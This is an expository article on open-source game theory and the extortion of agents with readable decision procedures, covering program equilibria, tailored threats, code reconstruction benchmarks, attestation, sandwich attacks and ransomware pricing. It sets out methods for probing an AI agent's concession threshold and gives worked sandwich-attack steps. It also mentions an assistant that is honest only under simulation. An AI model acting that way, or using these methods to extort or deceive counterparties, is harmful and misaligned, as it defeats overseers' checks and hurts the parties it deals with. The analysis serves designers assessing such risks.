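# Exploitation and extortion of agents whose decision procedures can be read

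## Games between agents that can read each other's code

An agent's decision procedure is the rule by which it chooses its actions. A program's rule is its source code, an AI model's is its weights, and a company's is its bylaws. The procedure is readable when another agent can inspect it or reconstruct it well enough to predict what the agent will do. An agent with a readable procedure can prove to others that it will keep its side of a bargain, but those who read the procedure also learn what the agent gives up under pressure and how much pressure that takes. Open-source game theory studies agents with readable procedures. Most of its results concern cooperation, but the same few ideas underlie extortion and other ways of exploiting these agents.

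### Payoffs, best responses and commitment

A game consists of players, the actions open to each of them, and a payoff for each player at every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that measures how good the outcome is for that player, all things considered. An action is a best response if no other action would give the player a higher payoff while the others' actions stay fixed. A combination of actions is a Nash equilibrium if every player's action is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing only their own action.

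The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate (C) or to defect (D). Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses these payoffs, with player 1's number first:

| | Player 2: C | Player 2: D |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1: D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the other player does, switching from C to D raises a player's own payoff by 1 and lowers the other's by 2. Defection is therefore always the best response, and mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, though both players would prefer mutual cooperation. If the game is played only once, players cannot punish a defector in a later round.

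A player who can visibly give up some freedom of choice changes the game. Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer (2007), in *Commitment and Extortion*, give a small case. Row chooses top or bottom, Column chooses left or right, and top always pays Row 1 more than bottom does. Column expects top and picks left, which leaves Row with 1 and Column with 3. Now suppose Row binds itself to bottom and convinces Column that it has done so. Column would get 0 from left and 1 from right, so it picks right, and Row gets 2. Row has doubled its payoff by ruling out its own better action. (If Column has meanwhile bound itself to left, and neither has heard of the other's commitment, both get 0.)

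The economist Schelling (1980) treats the power to commit oneself as equivalent to having the first move. Game theorists call the player who commits first the leader, and the player who observes the commitment and replies the follower. Software can easily take the leader's role because, as Harrenstein and colleagues point out, an agent that nobody can reprogram while it is running is in effect committed to its specification.

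### Program games

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) let players commit to programs instead of the plain actions considered so far. In a program game, each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs before it acts. The idea goes back to John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can open and compare with something else. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in the game of choosing programs, meaning that no player gains by switching only its own program.

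Tennenholtz's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise. LaVictoire et al. (2014) named it CliqueBot and noted that the idea was older than Tennenholtz's paper. Two CliqueBots cooperate and earn 2 each. If one player submits any other program, CliqueBot defects and that player earns at most 1, so neither player gains by switching. Cooperation is thus an equilibrium of a game played once, with no reputation at stake. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, since neither player can earn more than 1 against such an opponent.

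CliqueBot's weakness is that it compares the text of the two programs rather than their behaviour. Critch observes that two copies will defect on each other if one of them contains an extra comment, and the same happens if one programmer writes in C++ and the other in Python. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) presents agents that instead predict each other's behaviour by proving theorems about each other, with unlimited time to search for proofs. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) defines a version that a real computer could run, called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". DupocBot reads the opponent's code and searches all proofs of up to *k* characters for one showing that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

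DupocBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects, because it cooperates only when it has a proof that the opponent will cooperate, and a sound proof system proves only true statements.

Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if *k* is large enough. When Critch, Dennis and Russell asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the copies would do, around 95% predicted defection. Each copy cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, and neither has an instruction to go first, so both searches seem bound to run out. They succeed because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem, which says that if a proof system can prove the statement "if *p* has a proof, then *p* is true", it can also prove *p*. Let *p* be the sentence "DupocBot cooperates with its copy". If *p* has a proof of at most *k* characters, the search will find it and DupocBot will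 cooperate, making *p* true. The proof system can establish this from the code alone. Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem then yields *p* for every *k* above some threshold. Two DupocBots are also in equilibrium, because DupocBot gives an opponent 2 if the opponent provably cooperates and never more than 1 otherwise.

*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) lists finding an explicit value of the threshold for a specific proof system as an open problem. Proofs about a large neural network may also be infeasible, so *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies programs that simulate their opponent instead. One such program cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the simulated move. The ε stops two of these programs from simulating each other forever. If ε is 0.05, the chain of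 simulations ends after 20 programs on average, but the program also cooperates 5% of the time with an opponent that always defects.

The default action matters a good deal. CupodBot is DupocBot with the actions swapped: it cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent will defect. Two CupodBots with large proof budgets defect on each other despite their cooperative default, by the same argument from Löb's theorem. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, proved that when DupocBot meets CupodBot with an equal budget, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Their proof uses the symmetry between the programs. Swapping the two actions throughout turns each program into the other, so the two must play opposite actions, and DupocBot cannot be the one that cooperates with a defector. With Critch's payoffs, DupocBot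 gets 3 and CupodBot gets 0.

Under Tennenholtz's folk theorem for program games, a program equilibrium can produce any outcome the players could reach by choosing their strategies independently, as long as each player gets at least its minimax value. A player's minimax value is the lowest payoff the others can force on it when it replies as well as possible.

### Threats, offers and warnings

Barasz and colleagues call an agent unexploitable if it never cooperates when its opponent defects. DupocBot meets this definition, but the definition is specific to the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the worst outcome for a defector is that the other player also defects. It guarantees nothing in a game where one player can hurt the other for refusing a demand.

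A threat is a conditional commitment to harm the target unless the target complies, even though doing so would also hurt the threatener. An offer can be worded the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives the example of "Your money or your life", which could come from a robber or from the seller of a life-saving drug. The difference lies in how the outcome the recipient likes less compares with what would have happened without the proposal. A passer-by can normally keep her wallet without being harmed, so the robber's proposal is a threat because it makes refusal worse than normal. A salesman's holiday package is an offer, since a customer who turns it down is no worse off than normal. Philosophers disagree about which "normal" counts as the baseline.

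A warning differs from a threat in the speaker's motives. Someone who tells a trespasser that he will call the police would want to call them anyway, so he is passing on true information. Someone who says he will shoot the trespasser would ordinarily rather not do it when the time came. Schelling uses the word "threat" only for this second kind of statement, which needs a commitment behind it because the speaker would prefer not to follow through.

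Extortion is gaining a concession by threatening to do something that the threatener would have no reason to do for its own sake. (Harrenstein and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any set of commitments in which each player has committed as profitably as it can, given the commitments made earlier.) Exploitation, which includes extortion, is gaining at another agent's expense by using a known feature of its procedure, with or without a threat. For example, DupocBot exploits CupodBot without threatening it.

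### A threat in numbers

Suppose a threatener can lower a target's payoff by 10, which also lowers its own by 2, and demands a payment of 6. If there is no harm and no payment, both get 0.

| Outcome | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Target pays, no harm | 6 | −6 |
| Target refuses, threatener harms | −2 | −10 |
| Target refuses, no harm | 0 | 0 |

A fourth possibility is that the threatener takes the money and does the harm anyway. That would leave it with 4 instead of 6, so the target needs no separate promise that paying will prevent the harm.

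A target that simply picks its best reply will pay if the threat is binding, because paying leaves it with −6 and refusing leaves it with −10. If the threat is not binding, the target can work backwards from the end. Once it has refused, the threatener gets −2 for carrying out the harm and 0 for walking away, so it walks away. The target foresees this, refuses, and keeps its 0. The Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda on conflict between AI systems makes the same point about one-shot threats in general. Rational agents who cannot commit themselves would not carry out such threats, so the threats are not credible. People do not always behave this way. In experiments with the Ultimatum Game, where one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other can reject the split and leave both with nothing, players routinely reject unfair splits at their own expense. An agent that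 has learned from human behaviour might do the same.

To make the threat binding, the threatener has to change the situation it will face if the target refuses. One of Schelling's methods is to attach a penalty to backing down. Here any penalty above 2 is enough, because backing down then leaves the threatener worse off than doing the harm. Other methods remove the choice, as when a driver goes too fast to stop in time, or give it to someone who will want to carry out the threat. For a program, a line of code that triggers the harm on refusal is enough, if the target can read that line and knows that nobody can change it.

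A binding threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the target. Schelling argued against the view, roughly that of the game theorists Luce and Raiffa, that a threat works only if it would hurt the target more. If the threatener's loss in the example rises from 2 to 50, the target still compares −6 with −10 and still gives in, as long as the threat is binding. The threatener's loss matters only if something goes wrong and it has to carry out the threat.

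Harrenstein and colleagues give a procedure for finding the best threat against a target of this kind in two-player games. It starts from the outcome that the committing player likes most, which here is payment without harm. For every other action open to the target, it selects the response that hurts the target most, so the response to refusal is harm. It then checks whether the target would do better by disobeying. The target gets −10 by refusing and −6 by paying, so it would not, and the search stops. If disobeying were better for the target, the procedure would move on to the committing player's next-best outcome.

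So far the threatener has had to guess that the target picks its best reply. If it can read the target's code, it no longer has to guess, and it can use what it reads in three ways.

An agent that can read its target's code can fit the threat to the target. The demand of 6 could have been higher, since a best-replying target facing harm of 10 would also give up 9, because −9 is better than −10. A procedure's concession threshold is the largest demand it will meet under a given threat, and anyone who can read the threshold off the code can demand that much. The agent can also make a smaller threat for the same demand. Harm of 7 would be enough to collect 6 from this target, and the agent may lose less by inflicting 7 than by inflicting 10.

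An agent that can read its target's code can look for inputs that make the target give in. Critch and colleagues describe a CupodBot with a proof budget of only ten characters, playing against a program that always defects. The defection is obvious from the code, but no proof of it fits into ten characters, so CupodBot cooperates by default. With a budget of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects. An opponent that knows the budget knows how complicated its own program must be for CupodBot's proof search to fail.

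An agent that can read its opponent's code can also exploit it by committing first. A readable procedure reveals the agent's response function, which maps what an opponent does or commits to onto the agent's reply. If the target had bound itself never to pay, and the threatener had known this before committing, a binding threat would have brought the threatener −2, against 0 for leaving the target alone, so it would have had no reason to make one. But a target whose code picks the best reply to whatever commitment it finds lets the threatener commit first. The threatener does so, and the target ends up with −6 instead of 0.

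## Finding out what an opponent can read

Fitting a threat to its target, searching for inputs that make the target give in, and committing first all depend on what the opponent can see. The first task in judging an agent is therefore to list who can read what, and when. The list should cover more than the agent's direct opponents. For a company's purchasing agent that runs on a rented language model, it might begin like this:

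| Who | What they can read | When |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | The agent's messages and past purchases | Before and during each negotiation |
| The company hosting the model | Weights, prompts and logs | At any time |
| A supplier renting the same model | How the model reacts to any prompt the supplier tries | Before negotiations start |
| A former employee | The agent's instructions on the day they left | Until someone changes the instructions |

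For each entry, the designer also needs to know whether the agent can read the other party in return, whether the code shown is the code that runs, and whether the other party can predict the agent's random choices.

### One-sided and mutual reading

DupocBot needs its opponent's code to search for a proof of cooperation. If only the opponent can read code, DupocBot finds no proof and defects. In other games, one-sided reading can still help both players. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to simulate the other and learn what it will do. Both players can benefit if the only obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust, but only the simulating player benefits in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss.

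In their main example, Alice has $100,000 and is considering letting a company's AI assistant invest it. If the assistant is honest, she and the company each earn $25,000. If it is dishonest, the company takes all the money. With no way to check, she keeps her money in the bank and neither side earns anything. Now suppose she can pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate the assistant. In the better equilibrium of this new game, the company cheats 7% of the time, and Alice pays for the simulation five times out of six and otherwise invests without checking. She gains $16,250 on average and the company $25,000. This assumes that the assistant cannot tell a simulation from the real thing, or cannot act on the difference, because an assistant that was honest only in simulations would pass the check and could still cheat.

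Being able to read an opponent can also hurt an agent. In one game, the row player (Row) gets 2 and the column player (Column) gets 1 when neither can read the other. If Row can read Column's choice without giving up any payoff, Column can switch to an action it would otherwise avoid, because it knows Row will see the switch and adapt. Row then gets 1 and Column gets 2. A binding threat works the same way, since it influences a target only if the target can see it. The designer should therefore also list what the agent can read about others.

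### Code, weights, prompts and behaviour

An opponent who has the source code of a short program may be able to prove what the program will do in every situation. The weights of a large neural network rarely allow such proofs, but anyone who has them can run a private copy and try thousands of threats on it without the owner noticing. A system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a language model, may explicitly include the concession threshold, such as the highest price the agent may accept. Logs let an opponent see what the agent has conceded before. An opponent who sees only behaviour has to infer the decision rule from it.

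Duclaux and colleagues model intermediate cases, in which a program is uncertain which program its opponent is running, by giving it a probability distribution over the possibilities. An agent can also be partly readable. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a public wrapper program that handles all of a private agent's inputs and outputs. Users don't need to see the agent to verify that the wrapper ran.

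### Reading before or after a commitment

In the previous section's example, a target that has bound itself never to pay is safe only if the threatener finds this out before committing. A threatener who commits first and learns of the refusal afterwards has to carry out the harm, and ends up with −2 while the target gets −10. A target that refuses threats can therefore do worse by keeping its policy secret than by publishing it.

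A target that gives in does worse if an opponent reads its code early, because the opponent can then raise the demand from 6 to 9 before committing. An opponent who reads the code late can't change the demand it has already made.

Information an opponent has read can also go out of date. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, ran tournaments in which language models wrote programs after seeing the opponent's program from the previous round. The opponent could replace that program.

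### Whether the code shown is the code that runs

Suppose an opponent shows DupocBot a program that cooperates, then runs one that defects. DupocBot correctly proves that the program it was shown will cooperate, so it cooperates too. With Critch's payoffs, DupocBot gets 0 and the opponent gets 3.

Hardware can partly close this gap. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that can produce signed evidence of which code it is running, a process called remote attestation. Cryptographers can also prove that code has some property without revealing the code. But *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that such a proof concerns a fixed file and does not show that the opposing agent is running that file.

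Attestation can show that nobody has altered the code, but *AI Identity* (2026) notes that it cannot show whether the agent's intent is legitimate. According to *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026), an attested agent can still acquire new tools without anyone noticing, and most language models served from the cloud lack this kind of hardware protection. Where it is missing, a verifier can rerun the declared model on recorded inputs and compare the outputs. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a system that refuses to start an agent unless its model, tools and a fingerprint of its system prompt match approved versions. In the simulation that tested the design, this check ran only once, when a request first arrived.

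Outsiders often have much less information. *CertClaim* (2026) notes that users of coding agents can hardly verify that the advertised model is the one answering them, and that a provider may have good reasons to change the system prompt or other settings without changing the model. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) presents a method for identifying the model from its behaviour, which gives evidence of the model's identity but does not attest its weights.

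A promise or threat written into an agent's code is not very credible if the other side cannot confirm that the agent is running that code. But someone who has stolen a copy of the code can search it for weaknesses without any proof from the agent.

### Random choices and seeds

Some agents choose between actions at random. A program usually computes its random numbers from a starting number called a seed, so anyone who knows the seed and the code can work out the choices in advance. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that plays rock-paper-scissors, choosing each move a third of the time. An opponent gains nothing from learning these probabilities but can win every game by learning the actual draw. By the same reasoning, a target that refuses threats at random is no longer protected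 by unpredictability if its opponent knows the seed and the code.

Hiding the draw can also destroy trust. In the same paper, Alice gains 20 if she trusts a robot and it is honest, and loses 100 if she trusts it and it cheats. If she can see only the probabilities, she gains on average by trusting the robot when it is honest more than 100/120 of the time, about 83%. The robot's owner, Bob, earns more the more often it cheats, so he has no reason to make it more honest than that. But at 83% Alice expects to gain nothing from trusting it, so she cannot recover the cost of checking, and the only equilibrium is the one in which she walks away. If she could see the actual draw, there would be an equilibrium in which both profit.

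### Renaming everything in the code

One might hope to avoid most of these problems by hiding the code. A mild way to do this is to publish the code in a form that is hard to read. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's SPARC benchmark gives some idea of how well that works. It contains 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, written in Python, and asks a language model whether each one will cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The models saw the original code, a masked version without comments or meaningful class names, and a version in which random strings replaced every name. This is how often some of them answered correctly:

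| Model | Original | Masked | All names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 82.2% | 78.8% | 68.9% |

(GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Nano and DeepSeek-V3 had instructions to reason step by step. The other two do so by default.)

Replacing every name lowered the score of the smallest of these models by 13 points and barely affected the two reasoning models. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so an opponent today could probably do better. However, the strategies come from a public library that the models may have seen in training, and renaming leaves a program's structure intact, so heavier scrambling might work better. The models were significantly less accurate on strategies that make random choices.

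### Reconstructing code from behaviour

A stronger measure is to withhold the code altogether. RevengeBench, a benchmark from June 2026, tests how well language models can reconstruct programs they cannot see. Its targets are 75 game-playing programs, 15 for each of five games, including poker and a survival game called BattleSnake. Language models wrote the programs for the tournaments that Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) ran in *CodeClash*.

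The model under test watches the hidden program play 20 opponents in each of five rounds. In each round it can also write up to five opponents of its own, called probes, to provoke revealing behaviour. It then submits its reconstruction as working code. The score is the distance between what the two programs would do in the same situations, from 0 for identical actions to 1 for completely different ones. In poker, folding when the target would have raised counts as 1, while raising by a slightly different amount counts as close to 0. A model that starts at a distance of 0.5 and gets down to 0.2 has closed 60% of the distance.

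The twelve models closed between 34% and 72% of the distance, and GPT-5.5 reached 83% when it ran in OpenAI's own coding tool with high reasoning effort. Most of the reduction came from watching. In a comparison of four models across the five games, probes helped in 16 of 20 cases, but they reduced the distance by only 0.013 on average. Stopping opponents from querying an agent may therefore achieve little if they can still watch it deal with others.

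A second experiment tested whether a reconstruction helps an opponent win. Five language models each wrote programs to beat 20 of the targets, revising them over five rounds of 30 games. They worked blind (with only the rules of the game), with the reconstructed code, or with the target's true code. All five won least often when blind, more often with the reconstruction, and most often with the true code. The differences were small for GPT-5, the strongest challenger, which learned from its blind games and caught up over the rounds. For weaker models such as DeepSeek-v3.2 and Grok-4.1-fast, the advantage from the true code lasted because their blind play barely improved. The targets were the ones the models had reconstructed best, so a typical reconstruction would probably help less.

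The paper's main text reports 540 tournament runs and its appendix reports 720, though both report about 81,000 games. Each run has 150 games, so 81,000 games fits 540 runs, and 720 is probably a mistake. But neither number matches the design as described, since five challengers, 20 targets, three conditions and three repetitions make 900 runs.

Even reading an opponent's true code does not guarantee an advantage. Yang and colleagues let three models read each other's code from the previous round in Core War, a game in which programs try to disable each other. GPT-5's share of rounds won rose by 7.8 percentage points, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell by 1.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 5.5. GPT-5 looked at its opponent's code in only 12.8% of rounds and Claude in 99.3%.

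RevengeBench's main limitation is that its targets were fixed programs that did not adapt, hide their strategy or react to probes. An agent that did would be harder to reconstruct. The score also covers only situations that came up in play. An agent may never face a threat in ordinary business, so an opponent could predict nearly everything it does and still not know its concession threshold.

The opponent has to make demands to find the threshold. Suppose it lies somewhere between 0 and 10 and the agent always answers the same demand in the same way. An opponent who starts at 5 and halves the range after each answer will know the threshold to within about 0.3 after five demands. This is easy for anyone who can keep returning as a new customer.

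A threat can be profitable even if the target will probably refuse. In the earlier example, the threatener gets 6 if the target pays and −2 if it refuses. If the target pays with probability *p*, a binding threat is worth 6*p* − 2(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive whenever *p* is above 25%. Alice, by contrast, needed the robot to be honest 83% of the time before trusting it was worthwhile. These thresholds depend on the payoffs, but here an opponent could profit from a reconstruction far too unreliable to justify trust.

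## Working out how far a threat can be fitted to its target

A threatener who must guess how much its target will concede sometimes asks for too little, and sometimes asks for too much and has to carry out the threat. A threatener who can read the target's concession threshold avoids both mistakes. The difference in their expected profits is the value of knowing the threshold, which a designer can estimate before deploying the agent.

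### Guessing the threshold and reading it

Suppose a threatener can do its target harm *h*, which is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 10. The amount depends on the target's circumstances, such as how badly it needs the files the threatener could destroy. The target pays any demand up to *h* and refuses anything higher. Threats are binding, and carrying one out costs the threatener 2.

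A threatener who cannot see *h* has to make the same demand, *d*, of every target. The target refuses with probability *d*/10, since that is the chance that *h* is below *d*. The threatener therefore expects

*d*(1 − *d*/10) − 2(*d*/10) = 0.8*d* − 0.1*d*²

which is highest when *d* is 4. Six times out of ten the target pays 4. The other four times *h* is below 4, so the target refuses and suffers a harm of 2 on average. The threatener expects 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 2 = 1.6, and the target loses 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.2.

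A threatener who can read *h* demands exactly *h*. The target always pays, so on average the threatener gains 5 and the target loses 5, and the threatener never carries out the threat.

Reading the threshold therefore increases the threatener's gain by 5 − 1.6 = 3.4. Only 1.8 of this comes from the target, whose loss rises from 3.2 to 5. The other 1.6 comes from harm that no longer happens, from which each side had lost 0.8 on average.

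Reading also removes one of the target's protections. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on when extortion is feasible, lists as one condition that the threatener can gain much more than it can lose. If the threatener loses 10 instead of 2 by carrying out a threat, it cannot expect to gain from any demand when it has to guess. A threatener who can read *h* still expects to gain 5, because it never has to carry out the threat.

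### When a threat costs something to prepare

Most threats also cost something before anyone makes a demand. The threatener may have to break into a network or buy equipment. Suppose this preparation costs 2.

A threatener who has to guess would now expect a net gain of 1.6 − 2 = −0.4, so it makes no threats and the target loses nothing. A threatener who can read *h* prepares a threat whenever *h* is above 2, which is 80% of the time. It then collects 6 on average, so its expected net gain is 0.8 × (6 − 2) = 3.2, and the target's expected loss is 0.8 × 6 = 4.8.

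| Cost of preparing | Can the threatener read *h*? | Threatener expects | Target expects | How often the harm happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 1.6 | −3.2 | 40% |
| 0 | Yes | 5 | −5 | Never |
| 2 | No | 0 | 0 | Never |
| 2 | Yes | 3.2 | −4.8 | Never |

If threats take so little to prepare that the target would face them anyway, reading the target's threshold removes the wasteful harm that follows a refusal. If they take a lot to prepare, reading the threshold makes it worthwhile to prepare threats that nobody would otherwise have made, and this preparation wastes 1.6 on average. The target does worse in both cases. A designer who counted only threats that were carried out would miss this, because a target with a readable threshold never suffers the threatened harm.

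Even a rough reading of the target can make a threat worthwhile when it otherwise would not be. Suppose the threatener learns only whether *h* is above or below 5. If it is above, the threatener demands 5, which every such target pays, and keeps 3 after the cost of preparation. If it is below, no demand would cover that cost, so the threatener leaves the target alone. On average, the threatener gains 1.5 and the target loses 2.5.

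To do this calculation for a real agent, the designer needs to know how much harm others could do to it, the largest demand it would meet at each level of harm, and how much they would lose by preparing and carrying out a threat. The even spread from 0 to 10 is only for convenience. With real data, the share of cases in which the agent would refuse a demand replaces *d*/10. Only secrecy protects the agent if the result is below zero for a threatener who guesses and well above zero for one who reads the agent's decision procedure.

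### Fitting the harm to a fixed demand

Sometimes the threatener wants one particular thing, such as a password or a vote, and can choose only how much harm to prepare. Suppose the threatener gains 6 from the concession and the target loses *t* by making it, where *t* is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 10. The target gives in to any threatened harm of at least *t*. The threatener loses 0.5 for each unit of harm it prepares and, as before, 2 if it carries out the threat.

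A threatener who cannot see *t* does best to prepare a harm of 10, which works on every target. This costs 5 and leaves a profit of 1. A threatener who can read *t* prepares a harm of exactly *t*, which costs 2.5 on average and leaves 3.5. The target gives in either way and loses 5 on average, so the threatener gets the whole benefit of reading *t*. However, if the harm happens anyway, it will average 5 instead of 10.

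If each unit of harm costs 1 to prepare, a threatener who has to guess *t* makes no threats, because a harm of 10 costs more than the concession is worth and smaller harms fail too often. A threatener who can read *t* threatens whenever *t* is below 6. It expects to gain 1.8, and the target loses 1.8 on average. It picks the targets that give in most easily, whereas a threatener who could adjust the demand picked the ones with the most to lose.

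### Slippage limits on decentralised exchanges

Traders on decentralised cryptocurrency exchanges publish something very like a concession threshold with every trade. These exchanges are blockchain programs that swap one cryptocurrency for another out of a shared pool. Each trade moves the price, and other trades may go through first, so a trader sets a slippage tolerance, the largest shortfall they will accept. If the shortfall would be larger, the exchange cancels the trade.

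On some blockchains, pending trades wait in a public queue called the mempool. *The Walls Have Ears* (2025) describes how attackers watch this queue for trades they can profitably "sandwich". The attacker buys the same token just before the victim does, which raises the price the victim pays, and sells it just afterwards.

Lin, Li and Lai (2026), in *How Much Must a Private Mempool Hide?*, give formulas for the largest purchase the attacker can make first and for the resulting profit. They apply to a common type of exchange that keeps the product of the two amounts in its pool constant, leaving out trading fees. Suppose the pool holds $1,000,000 and 1,000,000 tokens, and a trader wants to spend $20,000 with a tolerance of 1%. Undisturbed, the trader would get 19,608 tokens, so the exchange will cancel the trade if it would yield fewer than 19,412. The attack has three steps:

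1. The attacker buys 5,062 tokens for $5,088.
2. The trader spends $20,000 and gets 19,412 tokens, exactly the minimum.
3. The attacker sells its 5,062 tokens for $5,292.

The attacker gains $204. The trader ends up with 196 fewer tokens, worth about the same amount at the pool's final price. If the attacker had bought any more in the first step, the exchange would have cancelled the trade and the attacker would have made no profit.

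With a tolerance of 0.5%, the attacker could gain only $102, which leaves a profit of $2 if the attack costs $100 to carry out. But a tight tolerance makes the exchange more likely to cancel the trade when the price moves for ordinary reasons.

Hiding the tolerance protects the trader only to the extent that the attacker cannot guess a lower bound. Lin and colleagues show that an attacker who wants to be certain the trade will go through must plan for the lowest tolerance the trader might have set. Suppose the trader's tolerance is 2%, but the attacker knows only that it lies between 0.5% and 2%. The safe attack earns $102, compared with $408 if the attacker could read the tolerance. An attacker who doesn't know the size of the trade must likewise plan for the smallest possible size. In the earlier example, the threatener who knew only that *h* was above 5 demanded 5 for the same reason.

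The most recent figures on losses come from *No Place to Hide* (Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues, 2026), which covers sandwich attacks on six blockchains between July 2023 and June 2026. It counts only attacks on traders who had used private channels or other safeguards. It found 28.0 million attacks on Solana, about 71,000 on Ethereum, Tron and Base together, and none on Arbitrum or Monad. The attackers made about $385 million before fees, a rough measure of what traders lost, and kept about $346 million. On Solana, they made an average of about $14 per attack before fees.

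Attackers do better when they can see the trade. On Ethereum, 98.9% of attacks on public trades were profitable before fees, against 91.9% of attacks on protected ones. Heimbach and colleagues think this is probably because attackers have less information about protected trades. The gap was larger between two bots on Base. In August 2023, while a fault exposed pending trades, one bot succeeded in 99% of its 202 attacks and made $1,885 before fees. In early 2025, another bot attacked three wallets that made a similar trade about every two minutes. It apparently predicted the trades without seeing them, succeeded in 51% of its 239 attacks and made $206. The comparison is rough because the victims were different, but the second bot shows that regular behaviour can be enough to attract an attacker.

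*How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (2026) covers rollups, which process transactions on behalf of Ethereum and keep pending trades private. The median apparent sandwich attack there lost money, although most were probably not real attacks.

Partial secrecy can also fail if different services hide different things. One Ethereum service removes the slippage tolerance from trades and mixes in fake trades before showing them to outside bidders. A second service shows other details of some of the same trades. An attacker who matches the two feeds can pick out the real trades and learn more about them than from either feed alone. Heimbach and colleagues consider this a plausible explanation for a substantial class of the attacks on Ethereum.

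A sandwich attack exploits a trader without threatening them. The trader has agreed in advance to any price down to the limit, much like a purchasing agent whose prompt states the highest price it may pay. The attacker's task is also easier than it would be against most agents, because the limit is a single number and the exchange enforces it automatically, so the attacker need not worry that the trader will change their mind. An agent built on a neural network may have a threshold that depends on the situation and is not stored anywhere as a number.

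Landis and Schwartzbach (2024), in *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments*, treat a target's published tolerance as a ceiling on what an attacker can take, and note that fees and other losses keep the attacker from collecting all of it. They add that block producers might avoid these losses through contract commitments, which depend on what others commit to.

### Ransom demands

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can threaten to withhold the key unless they are paid. Many gangs also copy the files and threaten to publish them.

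*Economic Analysis of Ransomware* (Hernandez-Castro, Cartwright and Stepanova, 2017) works out what criminals should charge if they cannot tell their victims apart. If 40% of victims pay a ransom of $300, and each payment costs $10 to handle, the criminals make $116 per victim. Raising the ransom to $350 would make them $102 per victim if 30% paid and $119 if 35% paid, so the increase would be worthwhile only in the second case. A gang can find the best price by trying different ones, without knowing anything about individual victims.

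If the number of targets who pay falls in a straight line as the price rises, fewer than half will pay the price that earns the threatener the most. In the earlier example, however, refusals cost the threatener money, so it asked for less and 60% of targets paid.

According to Hernandez-Castro and colleagues, most gangs charged every victim the same in 2017 but could earn more by sorting victims into types, for example by the number of files on their computers. Many now seem to do something similar, judging by later Dutch police data. Meurs, Junger and colleagues (2022), in *Ransomware*, analysed 353 attacks that organisations reported to the Dutch police between January 2019 and July 2022. Criminals demanded more when the victim was insured and when the criminals had stolen data, and the victim's revenue and industry also seemed to matter. More than half of the initial demands were missing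 from the records, so the researchers estimated them statistically.

Average demands varied widely between gangs. The gang eCh0raix, which attacked small storage devices and left every victim a note with the same price, demanded €750 on average. Conti, which attacked much larger companies, demanded an average of €6.6 million. Gangs like Conti often name a price only after the victim has made contact, which gives them time to find out what the victim can afford.

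*Ransomware Economics*, a second Dutch study, separates the decision to pay from the amount paid. Using data up to the end of 2022, Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues combined police reports with cases from a company that helps victims recover. Of 430 victims, 28% paid. The median payment was €35,000 and the average was €431,002, so a few very large payments made up most of the total.

Among victims who paid, those with insurance paid about 2.8 times as much as those without, other things being equal. Victims whose data was stolen paid about 4.4 times as much as the others. (The abstract gives 5.5, but the regression coefficient works out to 4.4.) Payments rose by about 0.39% for each 1% increase in revenue. The text gives 0.12%, but that is the coefficient for whether victims paid at all.

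None of these three factors had a significant effect on whether victims paid, but backups did. Victims with fully recoverable backups paid in 11% of cases, compared with 27% for those with no backups.

This is roughly what one would expect if criminals fit their demands to their victims. Richer and insured victims would pay more, but not more often, because the demand rises with what they can afford. The pattern doesn't prove that criminals tailor their demands, since Meurs and colleagues note that larger companies may simply be able to afford more, and that people may bargain less hard when an insurer is paying.

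There is also direct evidence that criminals look for this information. Meurs and colleagues took company revenues from commercial databases that ransomware gangs also use, and they note that attackers may find insurance policies among a victim's files. *Ransomware Negotiation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cites the security company Team Cymru's analysis of Conti's negotiations, which found that the attackers often used public information to judge what a victim could afford and adjusted their demands to match.

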